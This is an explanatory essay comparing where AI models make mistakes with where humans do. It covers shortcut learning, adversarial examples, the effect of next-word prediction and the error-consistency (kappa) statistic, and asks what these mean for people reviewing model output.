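# Do Stronger AI Models Fail Where Humans Fail, or on Cases Humans Find Easy?

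## The question and why it matters for checking AI work

Artificial intelligence systems make mistakes, so the people who use them have to decide which answers to check. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text (and often images) and then answer questions, write code or carry out longer tasks. If a model gets four answers in ten wrong, its user checks everything or stops using it. If it gets one in forty wrong, few people will read all forty to find the mistake, so they choose which ones to check. It is natural to check the difficult parts of the work, because a human colleague would probably have made mistakes there.

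*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes routines that institutions have built around human error, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments so that none is left inside a patient. These routines work because we know roughly when and where people make mistakes. Whether they carry over to AI depends on where a model's residual errors fall, meaning the mistakes it still makes once its overall accuracy is high. If they fall on cases that people also find difficult, a reviewer can treat a strong model much like a strong colleague. But they may instead fall on cases that people find easy and would not think to check. Researchers disagree about which happens as models improve.

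### Two errors

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school-age mathematicians. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth, which the organisers had meant to be the hardest. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that only 6 of the 630 human contestants got full marks on the sixth problem and 55 others got partial marks, so the remaining 569 scored zero. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes the problem as much harder than anything an AI system had solved until then. Each model's failure on it is a human-hard error, meaning a mistake on a case that many people also get wrong.

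The other example is a picture of coffee mugs, some of them steaming. The question is how many of the mugs at the front are not steaming, and the answer is four. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a question that is straightforward for people but that several models, from more than one company, get wrong. This is a human-easy error, meaning a model's mistake on a case that nearly all people get right.

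Some cases are neither clearly hard nor clearly easy for humans, such as one that a quarter of people get wrong. How many AI errors count as failures on hard cases, and how many as failures on easy ones, therefore depends on where the evaluator sets the cutoffs.

Neither example shows how often its kind of error occurs, since many examples of both kinds could be found. The olympiad failure is also already out of date as evidence of what models can do. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported in July 2026 that a model from the Chinese company RedNote had earned full marks.

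An AI system that solves very hard tasks but fails some simple ones is usually said to have "jagged" capability. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with management consultants, uses the word a little differently, for AI that helps with some tasks and harms work on others that seem about equally difficult. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that the economist Joshua Gans credits "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and adds that the word remains only a description as long as nobody knows what a system computes internally. The word is also of limited use to anyone who has to check a model's work, because a system that fails a few simple tasks counts as jagged even if it makes most of its mistakes on hard ones.

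### Whose difficulty

Human difficulty is the share of people who get a case wrong, or the time a skilled person needs for it. The first measure comes from educational testing. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) explains that classical test theory summarises an item's difficulty by the proportion of examinees who answer it correctly. The error rate is the remainder, so if 30% answer correctly, the item's human difficulty is 70%.

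This number has to come from people, preferably before anyone runs a model on the item. Park and colleagues warn that "difficulty" otherwise comes to mean whatever is hard for the model. The claim that models fail on difficult cases would then be true by definition.

But which people? Three groups come up again and again, and a case can be easy for one and hopeless for another.

- Lay people. Kelly and colleagues have this group in mind when they ask for tasks that a person can solve with common sense or perception and no specialist knowledge. The mugs qualify.
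- Examinees. Park and colleagues use error rates from the Korean university entrance examination, which roughly half a million students sit each year. These are students who have prepared for exactly this sort of question. Olympiad contestants are a far narrower group: Google DeepMind (2025) calls them elite, pre-university mathematicians, six to a country. An olympiad problem that most of them solve would still defeat most adults.
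- Experts. Hardly any member of the public can repair a fault in a large computer program, so the share of people who fail would be close to 100% for every such task and would separate none of them. Here researchers use the time that a skilled person takes.

A task can take people a long time even if they rarely make mistakes on any single step. Copying a thousand figures from one table into another takes a long afternoon, but each figure is easy to copy. If a model miscopies one, whether the error counts as human-hard or human-easy depends on whether the researcher scores the whole task or each figure.

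Difficulty labels also need careful reading. Park and colleagues put every exam problem that up to half of the examinees missed into their "Easy" tier. That makes sense for sorting difficult exam questions, but a problem that half of a prepared cohort gets wrong is not easy in the everyday sense. When someone checks a model's work, what matters is how hard the reviewer finds the task. A tax accountant checking a return that a model filled in will find some entries easy that would stump her client.

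### Hard to do, hard to recognise, hard to suspect

So far, "difficult" has meant difficult to solve. A reviewer checks answers instead of solving the problem, so it also matters whether she can recognise a wrong answer and whether a given case would make her suspect an error.

One item from the Korean examination shows the first two properties together. It was a probability problem from the 2022 paper that 96.4% of examinees got wrong. The correct answer is 191. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that had to reply with only an answer, gave 13. A student who cannot solve the problem cannot tell from the page that 13 is wrong, so checking the answer is nearly as hard as solving the problem. Other hard problems are easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is a very long number can be infeasible, but a computer can quickly check a proposed pair by multiplying them. A reviewer with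 the right tool can therefore catch errors on problems she could not have solved.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an easy task. A user who wants a clean car lives 50 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. Versions of Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance is so short, but the car has to be at the car wash. The error is bizarre but nearly harmless, because the user reads the answer and probably knows enough to reject it at once.

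If the same sort of slip appears in step 140 of a plan that a model has written and is about to carry out, anyone who reads that step can recognise it as easily as before, but nobody may read it. Similarly, if a model counts the mugs in a thousand photographs and enters the totals in a spreadsheet, a 5 that should be a 4 looks like any other entry. A reviewer could catch the error by looking at the photograph for ten seconds, but nothing in the spreadsheet shows which photograph to check.

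These last two are alien errors, meaning human-easy errors that a reviewer has no reason to suspect. The absence of a reason for suspicion matters most in practice, and it depends partly on the reviewer. Reviewers of human work have clues, because Schneier and Sanders observe that people's mistakes tend to come at the edges of their knowledge, cluster together (one calculus mistake suggests more), and often come with an admission of ignorance. They argue that language models can be as confident when wrong as when right, and that their mistakes don't cluster around particular topics. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the words "local" and "opaque" to make a related point, that a model can answer one prompt correctly and give a plausible, confidently incorrect answer to another that looks much the same. On this view, a model's value to its users depends partly on whether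 they can find out where it is reliable.

An error can therefore stop being alien without any change to the model. A reviewer who has learned that a model miscounts objects in photographs will check its counts against the photographs. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), which treats jagged intelligence as a problem of how models fail as well as whether they fail, compares this with how competent adults handle their own weaknesses, such as a student who procrastinates, gets a D on a midterm and then works twice as hard. A known weakness requires some extra checking, but reviewers won't check for a weakness they don't know about. It is still unclear whether errors on cases humans find easy follow patterns regular enough for a reviewer to learn, or turn up somewhere new each time.

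### Error rates and shares of errors

Suppose two models handle the same 1,000 cases, 900 of them easy for people and 100 hard. Model A gets 5 easy cases and 20 hard ones wrong, while Model B gets 20 easy cases and 5 hard ones wrong. Both make 25 mistakes, so both are 97.5% accurate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 900 easy cases | 5 | 20 |
| Errors on the 100 hard cases | 20 | 5 |
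| Error rate per easy case | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Error rate per hard case | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all errors on easy cases | 20% | 80% |

Model A behaves as one would expect of a capable person. Model B errs more than twice as often on a hard case as on an easy one, so a researcher who plots its error rate against human difficulty can correctly report that its errors track difficulty. Yet 80% of its errors are on easy cases, because there are nine times as many easy cases as hard ones. The error rate per case rises with difficulty for both models, but only Model A makes most of its errors on hard cases.

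A person who reviews only the cases that look difficult will read most of A's mistakes. If she reviews the same number of B's cases, she will miss most of its mistakes, even though B is no less accurate than A and is better at the hard cases. How many errors she catches also depends on how well she judges which cases are hard and how often she recognises a wrong answer, so even proof that most errors fall on hard cases would not establish that people can find them.

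A little algebra shows when the two claims part. Let *h* be the fraction of cases that are hard, *q* the error rate on hard cases and *p* the error rate on easy ones. Out of every case handled, a fraction *hq* are errors on hard cases and a fraction (1 − *h*)*p* are errors on easy ones. Hard cases supply most of the errors only if

*q* / *p* > (1 − *h*) / *h*.

With one hard case in ten, the right-hand side is 9. Model A's ratio is well above that, since its error rate on hard cases is 36 times its rate on easy ones. Model B's ratio is only 2.25. If errors occurred at the same rate on all cases, which is close to what Schneier and Sanders suggest about language models, the ratio would be 1, and 90% of the errors would fall on easy cases simply because 90% of the cases are easy.

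The condition also shows how much the answer depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose each model's error rates on easy and hard cases stay the same. On a test where half of the cases are hard, about 69% of model B's errors fall on hard cases. In a routine office workload where one case in a hundred is hard, 73% of model A's errors fall on easy ones. A finding about where most errors fall therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular set of cases, and test designers often choose cases because they are hard or because they are easy. Error rates at each level of difficulty carry over better from a test to a workplace, provided that the hard and easy cases in the two places are of a similar kind.

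Overall accuracy cannot separate A from B. Park and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each solve seven problems out of ten, one missing the problems that examinees also miss and the other missing problems that examinees find easy. Telling such models apart requires knowing which cases each got wrong, how people did on those cases, and how much overlap would arise by chance. A statistic called error consistency, or κ, corrects for that chance overlap.

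## Reasons to expect errors like ours or unlike ours

Researchers have several reasons to expect AI models to make errors on the same cases as humans, and several to expect errors on different cases. Most of these reasons concern how models learn, but some concern the cases themselves and would apply to any system.

### Cases that are hard for anyone

Some cases don't contain enough information. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a mug is steaming, neither a model nor a person can tell from it. Other cases are ambiguous, such as a contract clause that two careful lawyers read differently. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) lists tasks that are hard for people and, as far as anyone knows, for AI, such as predicting stock prices and identifying hit songs. He also suggests that AI may not quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning,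 because it has only existing medical knowledge to work with.

Long tasks, by contrast, are hard because they offer more chances to slip. If a worker gets each step right 99% of the time, and her slips are independent, she finishes a ten-step task without error about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a model, but the model may need a different number of steps. Someone who multiplies two twelve-digit numbers by hand has to do 144 single-digit multiplications before adding anything up, while a model that can run a program needs one line of code. So the number of steps a person needs predicts AI errors less reliably than missing information does.

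Mistakes in a test's answer key can make an almost perfect model seem to fail where humans fail. Suppose the key is wrong on ten of 1,000 questions. A model that always gives the true answer will score 99%, and all ten of its recorded errors will be on the mislabelled questions. These count as human-hard errors because researchers score people against the same key. If a picture of an obvious cat is labelled "dog", nearly everyone will answer "cat" and be marked wrong.

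This arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the model has almost stopped making real mistakes. A model that scores 97.5% on the same test has 25 recorded errors. The faulty key can account for at most ten of them, and the other fifteen could be on easy or hard questions. Ordinary work usually has no answer key, so a reviewer can learn little from mislabelled cases about the mistakes they have to find there.

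### Habits learned from people

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up human mistakes along with human knowledge. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave short everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. One question was whether soup on the table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. It gets colder, since it isn't on the stove, but people and models both tended to get this wrong. Both did well when the soup was on the stove.

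People answered 71% of the questions correctly. When a second group of 70 people saw some of the questions they had missed again, they tended to make the same mistakes, so carelessness alone does not explain the errors. The model that best matched human answers, gemma-4-12b, did poorly on the same categories of question, with a correlation of 0.89 between its results and human accuracy. Studdiford and Lupyan then altered the activity of selected neurons in models and found that neurons responding to a question's specific content contributed more to this resemblance than those responding to its abstract structure. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching to reason about everyday events.

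However, gemma-4-12b was right only 61% of the time. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average, and their answers were less like people's. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a model that gets 10% of the questions wrong can share at most about a third of the mistakes of a person who gets 29% wrong. The model's remaining mistakes could still all be on questions that people miss, but learning from people doesn't guarantee this, especially since developers now also train models to give correct answers whether or not a person would have given them.

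### Shortcuts

The best-known argument for expecting errors on cases humans find easy comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

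One network recognised cows on grass but not in unusual places such as a beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Nothing in the training data marks location or grass as the wrong thing to learn. The most common training objective also makes networks likely to stop learning once they have found a simple rule that works. Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data rarely solves the problem, because a larger collection of photographs still shows most cows on grass. The failures appear on out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases unlike the training data. A cow on a beach is such a case for these networks, but a person can recognize it easily.

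We can't tell from this argument how many errors to expect. The shortcut gives correct answers as long as the cows are on grass, so the number of errors depends on how often the model meets unfamiliar conditions. Animals and people also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint, and a student who does well in an exam because he learned the chapter by rote. A model's shortcuts will therefore produce errors unlike ours only if they differ from our own shortcuts. They apparently did in image recognition, where *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found that networks shared many errors with each other but few with people beyond what chance would produce.

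These were image networks from before the current language models. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and human cognition, gives a later example in the Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were a bit smaller than average. Mitchell reports that in 2025 all the models they tested, which are now at least a year old, did substantially worse on such variations.

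### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the network is often responding to real information that people can't perceive, whereas many researchers had treated such failures as flaws in the network.

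Their definitions are easiest to state for a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change possible to every input. A non-robust feature is useful only without such changes. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

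To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training photograph slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled as a ship. A new network trained only on these pictures got 63.3% right on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. The new network had used the nearly invisible alterations to learn something true about how the ten classes look.

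Others have disputed how much this explanation covers. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether altered pictures affected the copies too. Many of the smallest alterations fooled only the original network, which suggests that they exploited a blind spot in that network rather than a feature of the data. Larger alterations mostly exploited shared features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features are bound up with things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural image features, since if they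 were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

All of this concerns deliberately altered pictures. On ordinary photographs, non-robust features usually help, which is why networks learn them. They would cause errors on ordinary photographs that humans find easy only if they sometimes pointed to the wrong answer without an adversary, and the relabelling experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

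### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that evolution had perhaps a billion years to develop seeing and moving in our ancestors' brains, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On this view, seeing feels effortless because most of the processing is unconscious, so how easy a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

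Narayanan replies that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would need a sample of all tasks, but AI researchers leave many out. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, because they are dull. They also tend to avoid tasks that seem hopeless for both. The remaining tasks are hard for one and easy for the other, so human and AI difficulty will look like opposites whether or not they are. He also doubts the evolutionary story, because abstract reasoning may depend on the older abilities rather than being a separate skill. Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, but people stopped citing it after deep learning greatly improved object recognition in about 2012.

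Moravec's paradox, even if true, is about which abilities are hard to build. A system that has an ability could still make its remaining errors on cases humans find hard or on cases they find easy.

### Likely text

Language models first learn to predict the next word in text from the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) therefore predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

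Decoding a simple cipher is such a task. In the cipher known as rot-13, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so every coded message has exactly one correct reading. In terms of probability, a model has to find the output that maximises

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

The left-hand factor measures how well a proposed reading fits the coded message, and the right-hand factor is the probability of that reading as a piece of text. If the model estimated the left-hand factor perfectly, every wrong reading would get zero and the right-hand factor would not matter. Because the model's estimate is imperfect, several readings remain possible, and more ordinary ones have an advantage.

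McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4, then a leading model, decoded rot-13 correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. It also did worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones. When asked to decode a message with a shift of 12, which is much rarer online than 13, it replied "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," although the message said that something was not exactly planned from the beginning.

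Errors of this kind could easily become unlike human ones, because the model replaces an odd but correct answer with one that reads more naturally.

The 2023 paper analysed only next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues left later stages of training for future work because they assumed these mattered less, but that assumption has weakened as developers have trained models more for reasoning. They therefore repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that uses extra computation to work through a problem before it answers (test-time reasoning). Their follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), reports that the model did far better on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least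 likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it generally used more computation when the answer was unlikely.

That model has also long been superseded. McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run code as one possible remedy, and many current models can do so. They claimed only that unlikely answers are harder for a model, so a model that gets every cipher right would not refute their theory, though it would leave no errors for the theory to explain.

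### Tasks that a computer can grade

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Sebastian Raschka explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that this requires answers a deterministic procedure can check, so the problems usually come from mathematics and code. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy argues that models' abilities "spike" around such subjects, so they seem like a polymath and a confused schoolchild at once. Narayanan similarly contrasts chess with law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but nobody can give a model instant, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments.

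This argument explains why a model might prove a theorem and then give silly advice about a car wash. But tasks that are hard to grade are not always easy for people. Legal argument, for example, is hard to grade and hard for people. Some tasks that people find easy are also easy to grade, such as counting mugs in computer-generated pictures, because the program that draws the mugs can supply the correct count. The argument therefore gives reason to expect errors only on those easy tasks for which developers have not built graded exercises.

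### Schneier and Sanders, and their readers

In their January 2025 *IEEE Spectrum* essay, Schneier and Sanders made a broader claim than any of these theories, since they don't expect a model's mistakes to cluster at all. A company using a model for a business problem therefore has to be sure that it won't get even a basic concept like money wrong. They suggested training models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. They also suggested asking a model the same question in several ways, which people would not put up with, and combining its answers.

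The essay offers no measurements to show that errors are spread evenly across subjects, and the arguments about shortcuts, likely text and gradable tasks all imply that they are not. These arguments predict clusters of errors in places where a reviewer of human work wouldn't think to look. Such errors would be unlike ours but still partly predictable. (Whether a model repeats the same error when asked again is a further question.)

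Schneier and Sanders also note some resemblances between AI and human errors. Small changes in wording affect models' answers, just as they affect people's answers to opinion polls. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, and people may do the same. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, both people and models did better on a question about directions when it mentioned a distant city instead of a nearby painting. Mitchell, however, writes that puzzling, unhumanlike failures have persisted as systems have progressed, and that skill at one task predicts skill at similar tasks in people but not in AI.

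Ray Dillinger, a reader who replied on Schneier's blog, objected that models two years from now will make different mistakes in different proportions, so anyone who adapts to this year's mistakes will be out of date. He added that the more attention a type of mistake gets, the more effort goes into correcting it.

### The errors that nobody noticed

Dillinger meant this as reassurance, but it is also half of an argument for worrying about what remains:

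1. Users, testers and paid raters notice some of a model's errors and overlook others.
2. Developers train the model against the errors that people report.
3. This removes a larger fraction of the noticed errors than of the overlooked ones.
4. Overlooked errors therefore make up a growing share of those that remain.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors a month, of which people notice 800 and overlook 200. Its developers eliminate 90% of the errors people notice, and the same work happens to eliminate 10% of the rest. That leaves 80 noticeable errors and 180 overlooked ones. There are fewer overlooked errors than before, but their share of all errors has risen from 20% to 69%. A user who judges the model by the errors she sees will think it has improved tenfold, when its total errors have fallen by about three quarters.

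Training on human ratings can have this effect without anyone intending it. If a rater approves an answer because she missed a mistake in it, the training rewards the mistake too.

The argument depends on step 3, which may not hold. A larger model or better training data might reduce both kinds of error in the same proportion, leaving their shares unchanged. Corrections might also generalise, so that a model trained on reported miscounts of mugs also counts mugs correctly in photographs that nobody checks. And automatic grading catches wrong final answers whether or not a person would have noticed them.

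The kind of errors that remain after selection also depends on why people overlooked them. When people can't tell that an answer is wrong, as with the Korean probability question, the remaining errors are on problems that humans find hard. Errors unlike ours remain when people could have recognised a mistake but had no reason to look for it.

Public ridicule could instead make models' errors more like ours. Anyone can see that glue doesn't belong on pizza, so when a chatbot recommends it, people share the answer widely and the company finds out. A subtle error in a proof is much less likely to spread this way. If developers correct the errors that people ridicule, mistakes on cases humans find easy may disappear first, leaving a larger share of errors on cases humans also find hard. This requires developers to fix the general weakness and not just the famous example. A model that has learned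 that you need to drive your car to the car wash may still tell someone to walk to the garage for new tyres.

Ridicule also reaches only the answers that people read, so it may do little about the same slip deep inside a long plan.

### What each argument predicts for stronger models

| Argument | What should happen as models improve |
|---|---|
| Missing information and ambiguity | These errors remain while others disappear, so the human-hard share rises |
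| Faulty answer keys | They make up more of the recorded errors on tests, with no effect on ordinary work |
| Number of steps | Errors become rare on short tasks and persist on long ones |
| Learning from people | Models err more like people at first, then less so as they overtake human accuracy |
| Shortcuts | Errors become concentrated in unfamiliar conditions, including ones that people find easy |
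| Non-robust features | Deliberate attacks keep working unless developers train against them |
| Moravec's paradox | Perception and movement lag behind abstract reasoning |
| Likely text | The gap between likely and unlikely answers narrows, and closes where accuracy is near 100% |
| Gradable tasks | Progress is fastest where a program can check the answer, whatever the human difficulty |
| Selection by notice | The overlooked share rises, unless corrections generalise |

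Several of these arguments can be true of the same model. A coding assistant could make fewer mistakes of every kind while its errors on short tasks shift towards odd, unnoticed ones and its errors on long tasks remain more common where humans also struggle. The arguments conflict most directly over a model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary work. If its remaining errors come from ambiguity and missing information, people given the same cases will disagree with each other or get them wrong, but if they come from shortcuts and selection, most people will get them right.

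## How overlap between human and model errors is measured

To compare a model's errors with people's, researchers give both the same cases and mark each answer right or wrong. They can then count the mistakes that a model and a person share. That count means little on its own, because two unrelated decision makers will still miss some of the same cases by chance, and two who are nearly always right will agree on almost everything.

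### Correcting for chance

The usual correction is error consistency, or κ. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it in *Beyond accuracy* from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and medical researchers use to measure how much two raters agree.

Suppose a person and a model each name the object in 100 pictures. The person gets 80 right and the model 90, and there are 8 pictures that both get wrong.

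| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Model wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the share of pictures that the human and the model both get right or both get wrong. In this example, it is (78 + 8) / 100 = 0.86.

The chance agreement, *c*_exp, is what we would expect if the two made their errors independently. For accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ it is

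*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

κ is the part of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the pair covers:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp) = 0.12 / 0.26 ≈ 0.46.

A κ of 1 means that the two are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. A κ of 0 means that they share as many errors as chance would produce, which is two in this example, and a negative κ means that they share fewer.

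*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete interpretation of κ for two decision makers who are equally accurate. If κ is 0.3, their results look as though one had copied the other on 30% of the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

### When the model is more accurate than the person

The model in the example makes only 10 errors, so it can share at most 10 of the person's 20, and at least 10 cases will count as disagreements. In general, *c*_obs can't exceed 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂|, which also limits κ. The table shows the limits when the person is right 80% of the time.

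| Model accuracy | Chance agreement | Highest possible κ | Lowest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.15 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.35 | −0.09 |
| 98% | 0.79 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

κ is highest when a model errs only on pictures the person also missed, and lowest when it errs only on pictures the person got right. At 98% accuracy, these two values differ by less than 0.2.

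This makes κ easy to misread. A model that is right 98% of the time and shares both of its errors with the person has a κ of 0.15. So does a model that is right 90% of the time and makes 6 of its 10 errors on pictures the person got right. If κ falls from one version of a model to the next, the cause may therefore be higher accuracy rather than errors less like a person's.

A model can have a positive κ even when most of its errors fall outside the hard cases. As with Model B earlier, the 90% model's error rate is higher where the person failed (20% against 7.5%), but 60% of its errors are on cases the person got right.

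The same limit affects real benchmarks. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) studied model-vs-human, a widely used collection of distorted and stylised pictures with people's answers to them. They calculated that no pattern of right and wrong answers could achieve an average κ above 0.674 with those people. This maximum occurs at an accuracy of only 67%, and the highest possible κ falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

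Dividing κ by its highest possible value makes the comparison fairer. The model with 8 shared errors out of 10 then scores 0.75, the one with 4 out of 10 scores 0.25, and the 98% model scores 1. But the 98% model made only two errors, so its score depends on very little evidence. If one of those errors had been on a picture the person got right, the score would have been 0.38.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing cases that people get right about half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied results, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes κ easier to interpret but doesn't help much with very accurate models. A model that is right 98% of the time can match few of the errors of someone who is wrong half the time, so its κ can't exceed 0.04.

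### Shared difficulty

κ can also be written in a way that shows what it has to do with difficulty. For each case, let *m* be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *h* be the same for the person. The expression

*mh* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *h*) = 1 − *m* − *h* + 2*mh*

is 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't, so its average over all cases is *c*_obs. Chance agreement has the same form, with the product of the two accuracies in place of the average of *mh*. Subtracting one from the other leaves twice the difference between the average of *mh* and the product of the averages, and that difference is the covariance of *m* and *h*. So

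κ = 2 Cov(*m*, *h*) / (1 − *c*_exp).

In the example, the human and the model are both right on 78% of the pictures, and chance would give 72%. The covariance is the difference, 0.06. Doubling it gives 0.12, and 0.12 / 0.26 is again 0.46.

The derivation also holds when *h* is between 0 and 1. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, set *h* to the share of people who got the case right. κ is then positive if the model tends to succeed on the cases that more people get right, so they call it a measure of difficulty alignment. A group is also better than one person for deciding whether a model's error was on a case humans find hard, since one person may miss an easy picture through inattention.

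For each of 80 black silhouettes of objects, Athreya and Malladi compared whether a model succeeded with the share of ten people who had succeeded in an earlier study. Among the models that beat the average person, the correlation was 0.53 for SigLIP, an image-and-text model, and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, so Claude's errors were much more concentrated on the silhouettes that people found hard.

κ is not fully independent of accuracy. They also argue that the two can vary independently, because accuracy fixes only the average of *m*. But when *m* can only be 0 or 1, its average also determines how much it varies, so a model that is almost always right has almost no variation left to correlate with anything.

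### The human ceiling

People don't all make exactly the same mistakes, so expecting a κ of 1 from a model would be unreasonable. Researchers therefore compare a model's κ with the human ceiling, which is the agreement between one person and another. Among the ten people in Athreya and Malladi's study, κ averaged 0.489 over all 45 pairs and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. By that measure, a model with a κ of 0.46 agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

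The ceiling depends on the cases and on how people see them. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found that people's error consistency with one another dropped sharply on pictures so distorted that they could only guess what was there. In *HumanVQA* (2026), where people and models answered questions about pictures, the κ between one participant and the others was 0.63 and 0.51 in the two longer viewing conditions, but 0.37 and 0.39 in the brief ones. The best models reached a κ of about 0.4 with the human consensus, which would be well below the ceiling for longer viewing and about level with the ceiling for brief viewing.

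A model's κ with people can also exceed the human ceiling, which is a standard of comparison and not an upper limit. Suppose five people each miss the same 10 hard pictures out of 100, and each also misses 10 others that nobody else misses. Any two people then have a κ of 0.38. A model that misses only the 10 hard pictures has a κ of 0.62 with each person, because it makes their shared mistakes and none of their individual ones. This is why Wolff and colleagues could find a possible κ of 0.674 on a benchmark where people average 0.43 with each other.

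Differences in accuracy also complicate this comparison, because they limit how high κ can go. Of the 34 models that beat the average person on Athreya and Malladi's silhouettes, 30 had a κ below the human ceiling, but their higher accuracy may explain the shortfall. The ten people were right only 72% of the time on average, so a model that was right 90% of the time could not have scored above 0.44 against them, even if it erred only where they did. The other four models reached or exceeded the ceiling, which shows that a model can beat people's accuracy and still match their errors on this test. For each of the 30, we would need to know how far its accuracy exceeded people's before reading much into its lower κ.

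### How uncertain κ is

A single picture can change κ noticeably. In the worked example, if the model had made one of the eight shared errors on a picture the person got right instead, κ would have been 0.38 rather than 0.46.

Researchers had often published κ without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by bootstrapping. For a test with 400 cases, they draw 400 results at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate κ. They repeat this many times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the κ values is the confidence interval.

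They also simulated pairs of decision makers whose true κ was 0.5. With 400 trials, the interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines on the model-vs-human benchmark. The interval was wider when accuracy was close to 0% or 100%. Estimates at those extremes also tended to be too low, because a random sample may include no errors by one of the two, which makes κ zero.

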